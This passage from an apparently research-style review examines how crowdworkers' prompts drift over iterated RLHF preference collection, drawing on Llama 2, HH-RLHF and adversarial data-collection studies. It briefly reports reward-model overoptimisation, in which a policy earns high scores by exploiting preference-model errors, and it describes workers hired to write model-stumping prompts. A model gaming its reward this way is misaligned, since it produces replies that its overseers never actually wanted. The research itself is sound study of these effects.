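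Suggesting a subject for half of the conversations, again chosen at random, would help. If a worker's openings get worse only when she has to choose her own subject, she is probably running out of ideas.

With 30 workers doing ten sessions each, the company would have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference, assuming the average length of a worker's last ten openings typically varies by about 30% from one session to another. If paid workers' openings shortened as quickly as the Reddit comments did, and a break fully reversed the shortening, the difference after 15 conversations would be around 25%.

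Testing for boredom would require a longer experiment. The company could recruit everyone at once and randomly choose half of them to start four weeks later. In week 5, both groups would talk to the same assistant under the same instructions, and analysts would compare their first opening messages of the day, when everyone is rested. Vague or repetitive openings from the experienced group would suggest boredom or a shortage of ideas, while shorter openings with the same amount of detail would suggest practice. The analysis would also have to account for people who had quit, since the most bored workers may have left by then.

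To check whether workers' standards had risen, the company could give a random half of the experienced workers a better assistant for the first four weeks. In week 5, all the experienced workers would choose between the replies in the same old pairs, many of them with two poor replies. If those who had used the better assistant picked the less bad reply less often than the others, but did equally well on pairs of good replies, their standard would have changed.

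## Telling worker adaptation from changes in staff, instructions and models

Most teams never run experiments like these. They have the records of an ordinary project, in which the user turns of a late round differ from those of an early one, and they have to work out why. Suppose the share of user turns that target a known fault rises from 11% in round 1 to 21% in round 5. Workers may have learned what the assistant does badly, but other changes could produce the same rise:

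- **New staff.** The company has hired people who would have asked such questions on their first day.
- **Self-selection.** People who enjoy looking for faults have stayed or taken on more work, and others have drifted away.
- **New instructions.** A manager has asked for harder questions, or reviewers have praised them.
- **A changed interface.** The chat window now suggests topics, for example, or displays a word count.
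- **Different model replies.** The new version answers in a way that invites a different follow-up.

In the notation introduced at the start, only a change that comes through the worker's experience n counts as adaptation.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

Several of these changes happened at once when Meta collected preferences for Llama 2-Chat, an assistant it released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared replies from two variants of the model, and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the assistant during that time. It published averages for each batch, some of which appear below. A token is a word or part of a word, and an example is one reply together with the conversation before it.

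| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 25.2 | 159.3 | 547.1 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 19.6 | 195.5 | 603.3 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 45.3 | 182.9 | 652.8 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 46.7 | 163.1 | 603.9 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 4.1 | 28.2 | 198.1 | 654.5 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 31.3 | 214.8 | 674.9 |
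| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 258.9 | 1,008.0 |

By "prompt", the fourth column must mean a single user message, because a prompt that included the earlier conversation would be hundreds of tokens long. The averages combine ordinary helpfulness tasks with safety tasks, in which Meta asked for adversarial prompts, so a shift in their proportions could change any of the averages.

Examples grew 84% longer from the first batch to the last. Meta attributes this to deliberately collecting more multi-turn conversations, but that explains only the growth in later batches. The average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch, 3.6 in batch 9 and 4.3 in batch 14. Over the whole project, the growth came mainly from the model's replies, which became 63% longer. User messages stayed between about 27 and 33 tokens from batch 6 onward. Someone who saw only the total length might wrongly conclude that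 annotators had learned to write more elaborate requests.

User messages changed abruptly once, when their average length more than doubled between batches 3 and 4. It stayed high for a week and then fell back. Learning and boredom are too gradual to explain this well. A temporary request for a special kind of task or a new group of annotators would explain it better. The change may have involved only a small share of messages. If one message in 20 contained a pasted passage of 500 tokens, the average would rise by about 25 tokens.

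Llama 2's last batch of preference data was 45 times the size of its first. Meta attributes the growth to taking on more annotators and to annotators working faster as they became familiar with the task. Even if familiarity doubled everyone's output, the workforce would have had to grow about 22-fold. If output per person had stayed constant and nobody had left, about two thirds of the people working on batch 14 would have joined after batch 7. A small group of experienced workers probably wrote most of the late data in HH-RLHF, but newcomers may have written much of the data in Llama 2's last batches. The newcomers' data could have hidden a good deal of adaptation among the people who had been there from the start.

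It also matters where new staff come from. Meta found that human-written example replies from different platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance. Writing example replies is a different task from writing prompts and comparing replies, but adding a vendor halfway through a preference collection could plausibly change the data too.

### More near-ties and harder prompts

Annotators' ratings also changed over the 14 batches. They chose among four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The share of ratings at the bottom of the scale rose sharply, while the share at the top fell. Meta attributes this to better models often writing two equally good replies. That probably explains much of the shift, since under the Bradley-Terry formula choices become less certain as the gap in scores shrinks.

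However, a newcomer may be less sure of her judgement, and a tired annotator may choose "unsure" because it is easiest. The two model variants could also have become more alike, or the prompts harder to judge. Meta could have tested its explanation by giving late annotators some pairs of replies from the early batches. If the late annotators had rated about as many of these pairs near-ties as the original annotators did, people's use of the scale would not have changed much, and the cause would have to be in the prompts and replies.

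Llama 2's user turns also seem to have become harder, and the documented cause is that Meta asked annotators to start with relatively simple prompts and gradually move to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. To check whether the prompts had become harder, Meta had models answer prompts from each batch and scored the answers with a preference model. The median and maximum scores fell over time, which Meta took as a sign that the later prompts were harder on average.

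This check is useful because it applies a common test to prompts from different weeks, but a fall in scores between batches could come from a change of subject. A preference model learns from pairs of replies to the same conversation, so it would predict the annotators' choices equally well if it added ten points to every reply about tax and none to replies about cooking. Meta partly addressed this problem by finding, on a separate set of prompts, that the scores agreed reasonably well with people's ratings of individual replies on a seven-point scale. But even with a perfect measure of difficulty, we could not tell whether the prompts became harder because of the instructions, because of new annotators or because experienced ones had learned where the model was weak.

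### Difficulty that companies ask for

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta again made prompts more complex on purpose. It ran six rounds of training and, as the model improved, adjusted the prompts to target areas where the model still lagged. It also reviewed annotators' work and gave them systematic feedback. The resulting user turns could look exactly like those of experienced workers who had noticed the model's weaknesses themselves, even if the annotators were only following instructions. Anthropic's Slack guidance to its select workers creates the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

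Meta reports that Llama 3's prompts averaged 44.5 tokens, compared with 31.4 for Llama 2, and suggests that the tasks were more complex. Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. General English prompts made up 82% of the Llama 3 comparisons and averaged 36.4 tokens, while coding prompts made up 7% and averaged 113.8. If Llama 2's prompts were mostly comparable to the general English ones, about 8 of the 13 extra tokens come from adding coding and other specialised categories. This comparison is rough because the two models also divide text into tokens differently.

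Some companies now hire people to write prompts that current models fail. Uber (2025) advertised for freelancers to watch video clips and write questions that would "stump" language models, refining them over several rounds of testing. It paid by the task, expected the work to last at least a month at 20 to 40 hours a week, and favored applicants with experience in adversarial prompting. Terac's *Finance Professionals*, another recruitment notice, describes a trial of about 25 minutes in which candidates turn a financial workflow into a demanding prompt, run it in ChatGPT and refine it until the model fails. Terac considers candidates who do well in the trial for later projects at $110 an hour.

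This kind of recruitment selects people who can already find faults. If a preference project started hiring through such a trial in round 3, its targeting rate could jump even if no worker learned anything on the job. The new workers would also have used ChatGPT, which may share weaknesses with the assistant they will test.

A falling success rate is equally hard to interpret. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025) describes an expert who, while helping to train OpenAI's o3, could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that the model failed. With the newer GPT-5, he managed one or two. Staff changes can't explain the drop, since this was one person. But the model had improved, he had more practice, and he had used up his earlier ideas. Practice should have raised his output and the other two changes should have lowered it, so it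 is hard to tell from the count alone how much he learned. The count also leaves out his failed attempts, which may have changed more than his successes.

### Splitting a change into composition and behaviour

An analyst who knows who wrote each turn can separate how much of the change in an average comes from workers supplying different shares of the data and how much comes from workers behaving differently. In this invented example, the veterans are a fixed group from an earlier project, and the company hires a different group of newcomers for each round.

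| | Share of turns, round 1 | Share of turns, round 5 | Targeting rate, round 1 | Targeting rate, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 40% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Newcomers | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The overall rate in each round is an average weighted by the shares:

Round 1: 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 5% = 11%

Round 5: 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 5% = 21%

To find how much of the ten-point rise comes from the changed mix of groups, she multiplies each group's change in share by its average rate over the two rounds. The veterans' average rate is 22.5%.

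Composition: (+0.40) × 22.5 + (−0.40) × 5 = 9 − 2 = 7 points

For the other part, she multiplies each group's change in rate by its average share, which is 0.60 for the veterans and 0.40 for the newcomers.

Change within groups: 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 0 = 3 points

Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition and use it, for example, to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. Here, 70% of the rise comes from veterans writing a larger share of the turns.

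The averages matter because shares and rates both changed, so the split between composition and behaviour depends on which round's rates the analyst uses to value the shift in shares. At round 1 rates, composition accounts for 6 points and behaviour for 4. At round 5 rates, composition accounts for 8 and behaviour for 2. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but she should also report the range.

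The order in which the changes are counted can alter a study's conclusion. Jahani and colleagues attributed about half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 to different prompts, but they changed the model first. The new model raised similarity to the target picture by 0.0084, and the new prompts then added 0.0079. In the opposite order, the new prompts improve the old model's pictures by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance, and the new model then adds 0.0144. The prompts' share of the gain falls from 48% to 12%, and the average of the two orders is about 30%. Both orders are valid, but each credits the joint benefit of the new model and new prompts to whichever change comes second.

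### When newcomers become veterans

The arithmetic also depends on the veterans being the same people throughout. Suppose instead that 100 workers each write the same number of turns, and the company calls anyone with more than a month's experience a veteran. Round 1 has 40 veterans and 60 newcomers. By round 5, 40 of those newcomers have become veterans, and new workers have replaced the other 20, who left.

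Every number in the table stays the same, but the original 40 veterans rose from 20% to 25%, which adds 2 points to the overall rate. The 40 newcomers who stayed rose from 5% to 25%, which adds 8. The replacements target faults as often as the people they replaced did. The whole ten-point rise comes from the same people changing, but the calculation still assigns 7 points to composition. An analyst can avoid this mistake by treating each worker as a separate group and counting only people who leave, join or supply a different share as composition.

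Even when the same people change, new instructions could be the cause rather than adaptation. In the first version of the example, the newcomers' rate stayed at 5%, which is some evidence against new instructions, because instructions sent to everyone should have raised their rate too. It is no evidence against a message sent only to the veterans.

### Opening turns and returning workers

The remaining explanations make different predictions, so an analyst needs several comparisons:

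| Explanation | Do the same workers' opening turns change? | Do newcomers' opening turns differ between rounds? | Can it happen with a model that never changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-selection among existing staff | No | No | Yes |
| New instructions or interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different replies within a conversation | No | No | No |
| Adaptation to the task | Yes | No | Yes |
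| Adaptation to new versions of the assistant | Yes | No | No |

Opening turns are the best place to start, because workers write them before seeing any reply in the conversation. But they don't show what workers learn to do later in a conversation, such as pressing the assistant when it gives a vague answer.

To study that, a company could save some unfinished conversations and ask workers in each round to write the next turn. Because the history would be identical, any change in what workers write would have to come from the workers or the round's conditions. The exercise is slightly artificial because the worker did not write the earlier turns and might ask something else in her own conversation.

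Following the same workers over time removes the effect of changes in staff. The analyst compares each person's openings in round 1 with their openings in round 5, then averages the differences. Workers who left must be excluded from both rounds, or the comparison will again include the effect of self-selection, which can be large, as it was among Xu and colleagues' red-teamers. The result applies only to people who stayed. If the workers most bored by the project quit in week 3, it will understate how the job affects people in general.

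Each person should also count equally, unless the analyst wants to describe the whole dataset. Jahani and colleagues handled a related problem by limiting their main analysis to each participant's first ten prompts, so that those who wrote more would not distort the results.

### Why experience and calendar time are hard to separate

With several rounds of data, the usual next step is a regression with worker and round effects. For targeting, it could take this form:

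y = α_w + γ_t + β · n + error

Here y is the share of worker w's opening turns in round t that target a known fault. The worker effect α_w accounts for lasting differences between workers, such as a liking for puzzles. The round effect γ_t accounts for changes that affected everyone that week, including new instructions. The analyst wants to estimate β, the change in y for each additional week of experience n.

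If all workers start in the same week, an analyst can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of other changes over time. Suppose targeting rises by two points a week. Each week of experience might add two points, or experience might have no effect and managers might have encouraged harder questions a little more each week. Both explanations fit the data equally well because everyone's experience increases in step with the calendar, so data from more workers or more turns would not help.

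Staggered starts do not solve the problem on their own. Suppose Ruth starts in week 1 and her colleague Omar in week 3, and both their targeting rates rise by two points a week. In week 5, Ruth's rate is four points higher than Omar's. Her two extra weeks of experience could explain the whole gap. But Ruth's rate may always have been four points higher because she is keener on finding faults, and the weekly rise may come from the managers.

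The regression can't decide between these explanations. A worker's experience in weeks is the current week minus her starting week, so

β · n = β · (current week) − β · (starting week)

The round effects can absorb the first term and the worker effects can absorb the second, so β can't be estimated. Software may still report an estimate, for example because it dropped one of the round effects to make the calculation possible, but that estimate depends on which one it dropped.

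The most reliable solution is to assign starting weeks at random, as in the boredom test described earlier. Early and late starters are then alike on average, so the analyst can drop the worker effects and compare the two groups in the same week. More of the early starters will have had time to quit, so she should also compare how the remaining members of each group behaved in their first week.

Analysts can also assume that learning levels off. If people with more than a month's experience have stopped changing, any trend in their data must come from changes between rounds, and the analyst can subtract it from the newcomers' trend. This assumption is reasonable for learning an interface or guidelines, but much weaker for learning about an assistant that changes every week.

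Counting experience in conversations also means that it no longer increases in exact step with the calendar, since one person may have 80 conversations in a week and another 20. But workers choose their own pace, and they may speed up because their user turns have already changed. A worker who discovers a good template will complete more conversations that week, and an analyst could wrongly conclude from the regression that the extra experience led to the template. A company could avoid this by randomly varying how many tasks it offers each person.

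### What a frozen model adds

A company can also keep some workers on the original version of the assistant while giving the others each new version. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used this design for 20 rounds of about a day each. Workers wrote statements and earned bonuses for fooling a model, as in *Adversarial NLI*. One group worked without a model, one with a model that never changed, and one with a model the researchers retrained after every round. The groups worked at the same time of day, and nobody could join more than one.

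Workers fooled the frozen model at a roughly constant rate, while their success against the retrained model fell. Fatigue or running out of ideas should have affected both groups, so retraining is the best explanation for the difference. This is stronger evidence than the falling error rate in *Adversarial NLI*, which had no frozen model for comparison.

The flat line for the frozen model is harder to interpret, because individual workers may still have learned. In that group, 104 workers wrote 11,000 statements, or about 11 ten-statement tasks per worker, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the variation between rounds to differences in workers' success rates. When the set of workers changes, the average can stay level while each worker improves. The workers also wrote about the same ten passages throughout, so the easiest errors may have run out as they got better at finding them. Tracking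 individual workers would help to separate these possibilities.

In this experiment, workers wrote text for an adversarial task and did not hold conversations or choose between replies. In an ordinary preference collection, the company should randomly assign some workers to the frozen version and give both groups the same instructions. The difference between the groups' opening turns would then show how the changing assistant affected what experienced workers asked.

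The frozen group would still show adaptation, since its members may keep targeting a fault that retraining has fixed for everyone else. If the two groups behave alike, the updates had little effect on their openings, but both groups may have adapted to the task. Workers could also share tips on Slack, which would make the groups more alike.

### Newcomers in every round

The company can get a baseline by including in each round a small group of newcomers, who receive the current instructions and interface but have no experience of the project. If newcomers' opening turns change from one round to the next, either the conditions have changed or the company is recruiting different people. The company can rule out the second explanation by recruiting every group from the same source, with the same screening and pay.

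Strictly, only a newcomer's first opening is unaffected by experience with the project. With 30 newcomers and a true targeting rate of 5%, the share measured from those openings would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, too large to be useful. Including each person's first five conversations would reduce the standard error to somewhat under 2 points if the openings were independent, but the data would then reflect a little learning. The real error would be larger because each person's openings tend to repeat the same habits.

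Another invented project combines the comparisons. The original workers all start in week 1, and 5% of their early openings target a known fault. Among those who are still there in week 5, the rate starts at 7% and rises to 17% by that week, when a group of newcomers has a rate of 9%.

| Part of the rise from 5% to 17% | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 7 − 5 | 2 |
| The round's conditions | 9 − 5 | 4 |
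| Adaptation | (17 − 7) − (9 − 5) | 6 |

Suppose the company had also kept a random group of the original workers on the first version of the assistant, and that the workers in this group who didn't leave also began at 7% but reached only 14%. By the same calculation, they adapted by 3 points. The other 3 points of adaptation among workers on the updated assistant would come from their experience with its new versions.

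These results hold only if the new instructions affect newcomers and veterans equally. A request to "ask something more advanced" might do little for a newcomer but prompt Ruth to try word counts immediately, because she already knows they cause trouble. The calculation would count her extra response as adaptation, although it would not have happened without the request. The company could measure this interaction by withholding the new instructions from a random half of each group for a week.

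### Running old questions on new models

If the outcome is a win rate or the share of near-ties, the team still has to separate changes in the questions from changes in the models. It can run early and late opening turns on both an early and a late version of the assistant, as Jahani and colleagues did with their image prompts. They generated all the images for this analysis in the same period, including those from the model each prompt was written for, so that unannounced changes to a model could not affect only one side of the comparison.

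For preferences, the same people should also judge all four combinations of early and late questions and models, in random order during one period, without knowing when each question was written. If late questions lead to more near-ties than early ones on the same model, the change in questions affected the judgments. If the late model produces more near-ties than the early one on the same questions, that supports Meta's explanation for Llama 2. The method works best for opening turns, because a follow-up such as "make the second one shorter" makes little sense after a reply with only one suggestion. It can show that the questions changed the result, but the team still needs worker identifiers to find out whether the same people changed what they asked.

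## What changed user turns do to preference models, policies and evaluations

Suppose workers now set word limits four times as often as they did in week 1. Whether this harms the assistant depends on how training uses their messages. HH-RLHF uses them in the three ways described in the opening section, and a change in what workers ask affects each use differently.

### Three uses of one message

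Ruth's request for a 50-word birthday message is part of the context for the comparison that follows it and for every later comparison in the same conversation. In a conversation with four comparisons, the opening turn appears in all four contexts and the last turn in only one. A change in how workers open conversations therefore affects more of the training data than a change in their final follow-ups.

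A crowdworker's message becomes a prompt for the policy. Bai and colleagues have the policy write only one reply per prompt, because a longer exchange would need another model to play the user. The base and rejection-sampling tranches supplied 137,000 of these prompts.

A crowdworker's message can also be one of the ten or so examples that a model uses to generate synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated 369,000 prompts this way, about 73% of those used to train its policies. Bai and colleagues found that policies learned about equally fast from human and synthetic prompts, so they combined the two for variety.

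A model that generates queries by imitating a handful of human examples can also repeat their quirks. If 10% of the human queries set a word limit, a random draw of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one that does. Anthropic used high-quality queries as examples, which may have kept out lazy templates but may also have favoured the elaborate requests of experienced workers.

### When the mix of requests matters

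Let c stand for a context, meaning the history h together with the newest user turn x. In round t, a context occurs with frequency

d_t(c) = m_t(h) · q_t(x | h)

where m_t(h) is how often the history comes up and q_t is the user-turn distribution. Training the preference model means choosing scores r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ_c d(c) · E[log σ(r(c, y⁺) − r(c, y⁻))]

Here d averages d_t over the rounds in the training data, y⁺ is the chosen reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). E is an average over the pairs of replies and the workers' choices. Training the policy π means maximising

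J(π) = Σ_c d′(c) · (E[r(c, y)] − λ · KL_c)

The policy generates the reply y, d′ is the mix of human and synthetic prompts, and λ · KL_c is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

User turns enter both formulas as weights. With unlimited data and models flexible enough to treat every context separately, these weights would not matter as long as every kind of request came up sometimes. Each context would have its own best solution, however common it was.

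This argument also requires people to make the same choices in the same context, so it would fail if their labelling drifted. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) notes that language researchers usually assume a fixed labelling rule without saying so, although the assumption does not hold in general.

Real models have limited data and use the same parameters for many contexts, so how often each context appears in the data can matter a great deal. In an invented example, workers choose the longer reply 70% of the time when they ask for advice, but only 20% of the time when they set a word limit. A crude preference model whose only input is which reply is longer can learn just the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of request is.

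| Share of requests with a word limit | Learned chance that the longer reply wins | What the policy learns to do when giving advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Write long replies, as workers want |
| 50% | 45% | Write short replies, although workers still want long ones |

A model that can detect word limits would learn 70% and 20% in both cases. Larger models should come closer to this, since Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models depended less on the proportions of helpfulness and red-team data in their training mix.

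Anthropic also saw the weights affect a policy. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling a mildly annoyed user to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues believe they had trained these policies too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training. This shifted the balance between an adversarial task and an ordinary one, a much larger change than drift within helpfulness requests is likely to be.

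Iterated collection keeps the preference model up to date only on requests that workers continue to make. Ruth stopped asking about the cinema after week 1, so the only comparisons on that subject involve replies from old versions of the assistant. The new policy writes different replies, and nobody judges them. If the synthetic prompts still include cinema questions, the policy will be trained on them using a preference model that is out of date on that subject.

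Repeated templates may harm the preference model less than you would expect from how often they appear. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison whose outcome the model already predicted with 95% confidence produces a tenth as large a gradient on the score gap as a toss-up does. The model may soon predict a template's comparisons that well, but collecting them still uses money that could have paid for new questions.

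### How well preference models handle unfamiliar prompts

Several experiments have measured what happens when the prompts change on ordinary tasks. In all of them, researchers made the change, not workers.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a preference model on people's choices between summaries. They translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

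| Translated text | Preference model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Posts only | 70.3% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% |
| Both | 64.4% |

On this evidence, a new policy's replies should reduce a preference model's accuracy more than new questions from workers. But a worker who switches from asking for advice to setting word limits changes what makes a reply good, whereas translating a post does not change which summary is better. LeVine and colleagues also found that accuracy fell less than expected even when they replaced the posts with random words. The model may be robust to new prompts only because it largely ignores the posts when judging summaries.

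A change of subject can reduce a preference model's accuracy far more. In a maths experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), preference models were 97 to 98% accurate on familiar material but only 52 to 56% after a change of domain. The shift in user turns from camping trips to word counts is probably milder than that change of domain.

The training method may matter too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate preference model, and the resulting policy can also be used to score replies. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports a test in which models were trained on judgements of Reddit post summaries and tested on the same labelers' judgements of news article summaries. The DPO scores were less accurate on the news summaries than those of a separate preference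 model. However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that such scores do as well or better after a change of domain, and are less robust mainly when the wording changes. It is unclear which method works better when workers change their requests.

The prompts used for the preference model also need to resemble those used for the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies against 17 preference models. Results dropped significantly when the preference model and the policy trained on different collections of prompts, although starting the two from different base models had a larger effect. Preference datasets usually differ in their replies and labels as well, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop.

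A project that takes both sets of prompts from the same workers avoids this mismatch, but its preference model and policy then share any skew in what those workers ask. Scores during training can therefore look good even if ordinary users want something else.

### What the HH-RLHF results compare

Bai and colleagues trained their final preference model on all the data and tested it on held-out comparisons from each tranche. It was 74% accurate on the base tranche, 70% on the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% on the online tranche. They conclude that better replies are harder to tell apart.

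This explanation could account for the whole decline, even if what workers asked had not changed. If every pair of replies had the same gap in score and the model predicted that gap exactly, narrowing it from 1.05 to 0.71 points would lower accuracy from 74% to 67%. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both replies scored highly.

The three accuracies reflect more than the change in the replies. Experienced workers may have asked stranger questions, which were rarer in the preference model's training data, and their choices may have become less consistent. The online tranche was also the smallest of the three, so the model was trained on fewer examples like it.

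The controlled comparison of base and mixed data has the same limitation. Bai and colleagues ran it because their best online policy had about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier one. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base tranche, and another on about 15,000 from each of the three tranches. They then trained a policy against each model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data model.

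| | Base data only | Mixture of tranches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | About 44,000 | About the same |
| Training settings | Same | Same |
| Replies compared | Context-distilled model | Context-distilled, rejection-sampling and RLHF models |
| User turns seen by the preference model | Base tranche | All three tranches |
| Human prompts for the policy | Base tranche | All three tranches |

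The experiment shows that the later data was more useful per comparison. Its better replies are a likely reason, since they taught the preference model to distinguish good replies from very good ones. But the experiment cannot show what effect workers' new questions had. They could have helped through the preference model, the policy's prompts or both. Training both policies on the same prompts would have removed the last difference in the table.

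### Why the predicted Elo scores were too high

During policy training, Bai and colleagues tracked the rise in the policy's average preference model score on held-out prompts. Multiplying a difference in scores by about 174 converts it to Elo, so a rise of two points predicts a lead of about 350 Elo points over the starting model. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy in live conversations, the improvement was much smaller than predicted.

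To find out why, the researchers calculated four versions of the Elo scores:

1. The prediction from preference model scores on the held-out prompts.
2. The prediction from the same model's scores on the live conversations.
3. The Elo scores that would result if the preference model made every choice in the live conversations.
4. The Elo scores from the workers' actual choices.

The same preference model produced the first two versions, so the difference between them must come from the conversations rather than from label drift. Bai and colleagues call this difference "surprisingly non-trivial" and say it explains a significant part of the overall gap. Versions 2 and 3 were similar. The remaining gap between them and the workers' choices came from replies that the preference model rated differently from the workers.

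Bai and colleagues attribute the difference between the conversations to who wrote the assistant's earlier replies. In a live test, the two snapshots being compared write every reply. With a held-out prompt, older models wrote the earlier replies and the snapshot adds only the last one. The snapshot therefore responds to different histories in the two settings, a change in h that would happen even if the workers had learned nothing.

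Worker adaptation could have added to the difference. The people in the live tests may have had more experience than those who wrote the held-out prompts and asked different questions. If the first two versions still disagreed on opening turns alone, the workers' questions must have changed. Bai and colleagues report only the combined result, so although the Elo gap is good evidence that contexts matter, it is weak evidence about adaptation.

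### Does data aimed at weaknesses train better models?

If experienced workers increasingly write messages that target the assistant's faults, the project collects more data on what the assistant does badly. That data could be useful, or it could prepare the assistant for the wrong questions. The best experiments on this effect are from 2021 and studied text that people wrote for adversarial tasks. They used models that choose an answer or a label, not chat assistants.

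Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to three groups and had each worker write five questions about short Wikipedia passages. Two groups earned a bonus for every question that a model answered wrongly, with a different model for each group. A worker in these groups could double her pay if the model got all five wrong. The third group worked without a model. The researchers then built training sets of equal size from each kind of question and tested the trained models on 12 outside datasets. Some results for BERT are below, as percentages of exactly correct answers.

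| Outside dataset | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of adversarial questions | Trained only on questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 56.4 | 51.9 | 42.6 |
| BioASQ | 35.1 | 30.3 | 23.5 |
| TriviaQA | 28.6 | 24.7 | 16.1 |

BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones. Training on adversarial questions usually gave better results on tests that other people had written to fool models. The gap on the outside datasets often narrowed when the researchers added the new questions to a larger existing training set. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model generally gave worse results than keeping a random sample, which is relevant to preference projects considering whether to discard questions the assistant handled well.

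The experiment also shows how an incentive changes what people ask. Of 1,130 ordinary questions in one evaluation set, 148 began with "when". The figure was 103 for workers trying to fool BERT, and 50 among the questions that did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers noticed BERT was good at dates and asked about other things. The researchers assigned workers at random, so apart from chance, such differences must come from the different task and bonus.

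Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round of adversarial collection was not enough. In their 20-round experiment, described in the previous section, workers wrote statements with no model, a frozen model or a retrained one. At least three other workers checked each statement. For a neutral test, the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages, without trying to fool a model.

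After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate, but its progress then slowed, and by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on statements from the retrained-model group was then correct 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. The model trained on the frozen-model group's statements came in between, and the differences among the three models were all statistically significant.

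The retrained-model group also produced the most varied data, with 25,600 distinct two-word sequences compared with 23,300 in an equal amount of ordinary data. Its sentences became more complex over the rounds, while those of the other two groups stayed about the same. Targeting a model therefore does not have to narrow what people write. But each adversarial statement cost about twice as much to collect, and the advantage did not carry over to other subjects. On two outside test sets, models trained on any of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the model was before the experiment.

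The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wallace and colleagues found a benefit on the passages that workers had spent 20 rounds exploring, and none elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues found harm, but they tested mostly on material their workers had not explored. A preference project that covers many subjects thinly is more like the Kaushik study.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, found the opposite on outside datasets. Models trained on 2,000 adversarial questions averaged 58.8 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 52.0 for models trained on 2,000 ordinary questions. Workers fooled a strong model with fewer than 2% of the adversarial questions, so nearly all of them were failed attempts. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little data, because it is more varied.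 But ordinary data gave better results early in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, when each group had written fewer than 1,600 usable statements, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. One difference is that Wallace and colleagues started from a model already trained for the task on large datasets.

None of these results transfers directly to preferences. A question that fools a model comes with a correct answer that the model can learn from, but a worker comparing replies can only choose between the two shown. If Ruth finds a request that the assistant always gets wrong, the preference model learns which failure she dislikes less and may never be trained on a good reply. Targeting the assistant's weaknesses should therefore teach the preference model most when the assistant sometimes succeeds.

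More recent work applies a similar idea to testing preference models. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large pool of prompts for the cases on which two preference models disagree most. This produces a small, difficult test, but a program chooses the cases and nobody trains on them, so it doesn't show whether workers who look for faults supply better training data.

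### Simulations in which the users never change

Researchers often study iterated RLHF with simulated people because repeated human collection is expensive. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a preference model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human annotators, chose between them. The researchers then trained a much smaller preference model on those choices and used it to train a policy.

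In one study, repeated rounds reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting mistakes in its preference model. The small preference model's scores moved closer to those of the simulated annotator, with little further gain after three rounds. The best approach was to train each new preference model on the data from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original version each time.

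The instructions came from the same list in every round, and the simulated annotator never changed. The experiment therefore covered changes in the policy's replies, but not in user turns or in how annotators label replies. It also didn't cover multi-turn conversation, since each instruction received a single reply.

These omissions affect the advice to keep all the old data. Old comparisons become more valuable if workers stop asking about the cinema, because they are the only ones on the subject, but less valuable if workers' standards have drifted, because some contradict the new ones. Wolf and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether a reduced training set covered every instruction or repeated some and missed others. This is less reassuring for a project whose later rounds may contain no examples of a common request.

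In the simulation, progress slowed after three rounds while the test stayed equally hard. A real project might also show little gain after three rounds, but the cause could be that workers were asking harder questions. The assistant could be improving even if its win rate against a fixed rival hardly moved.

### When the same workers judge the result

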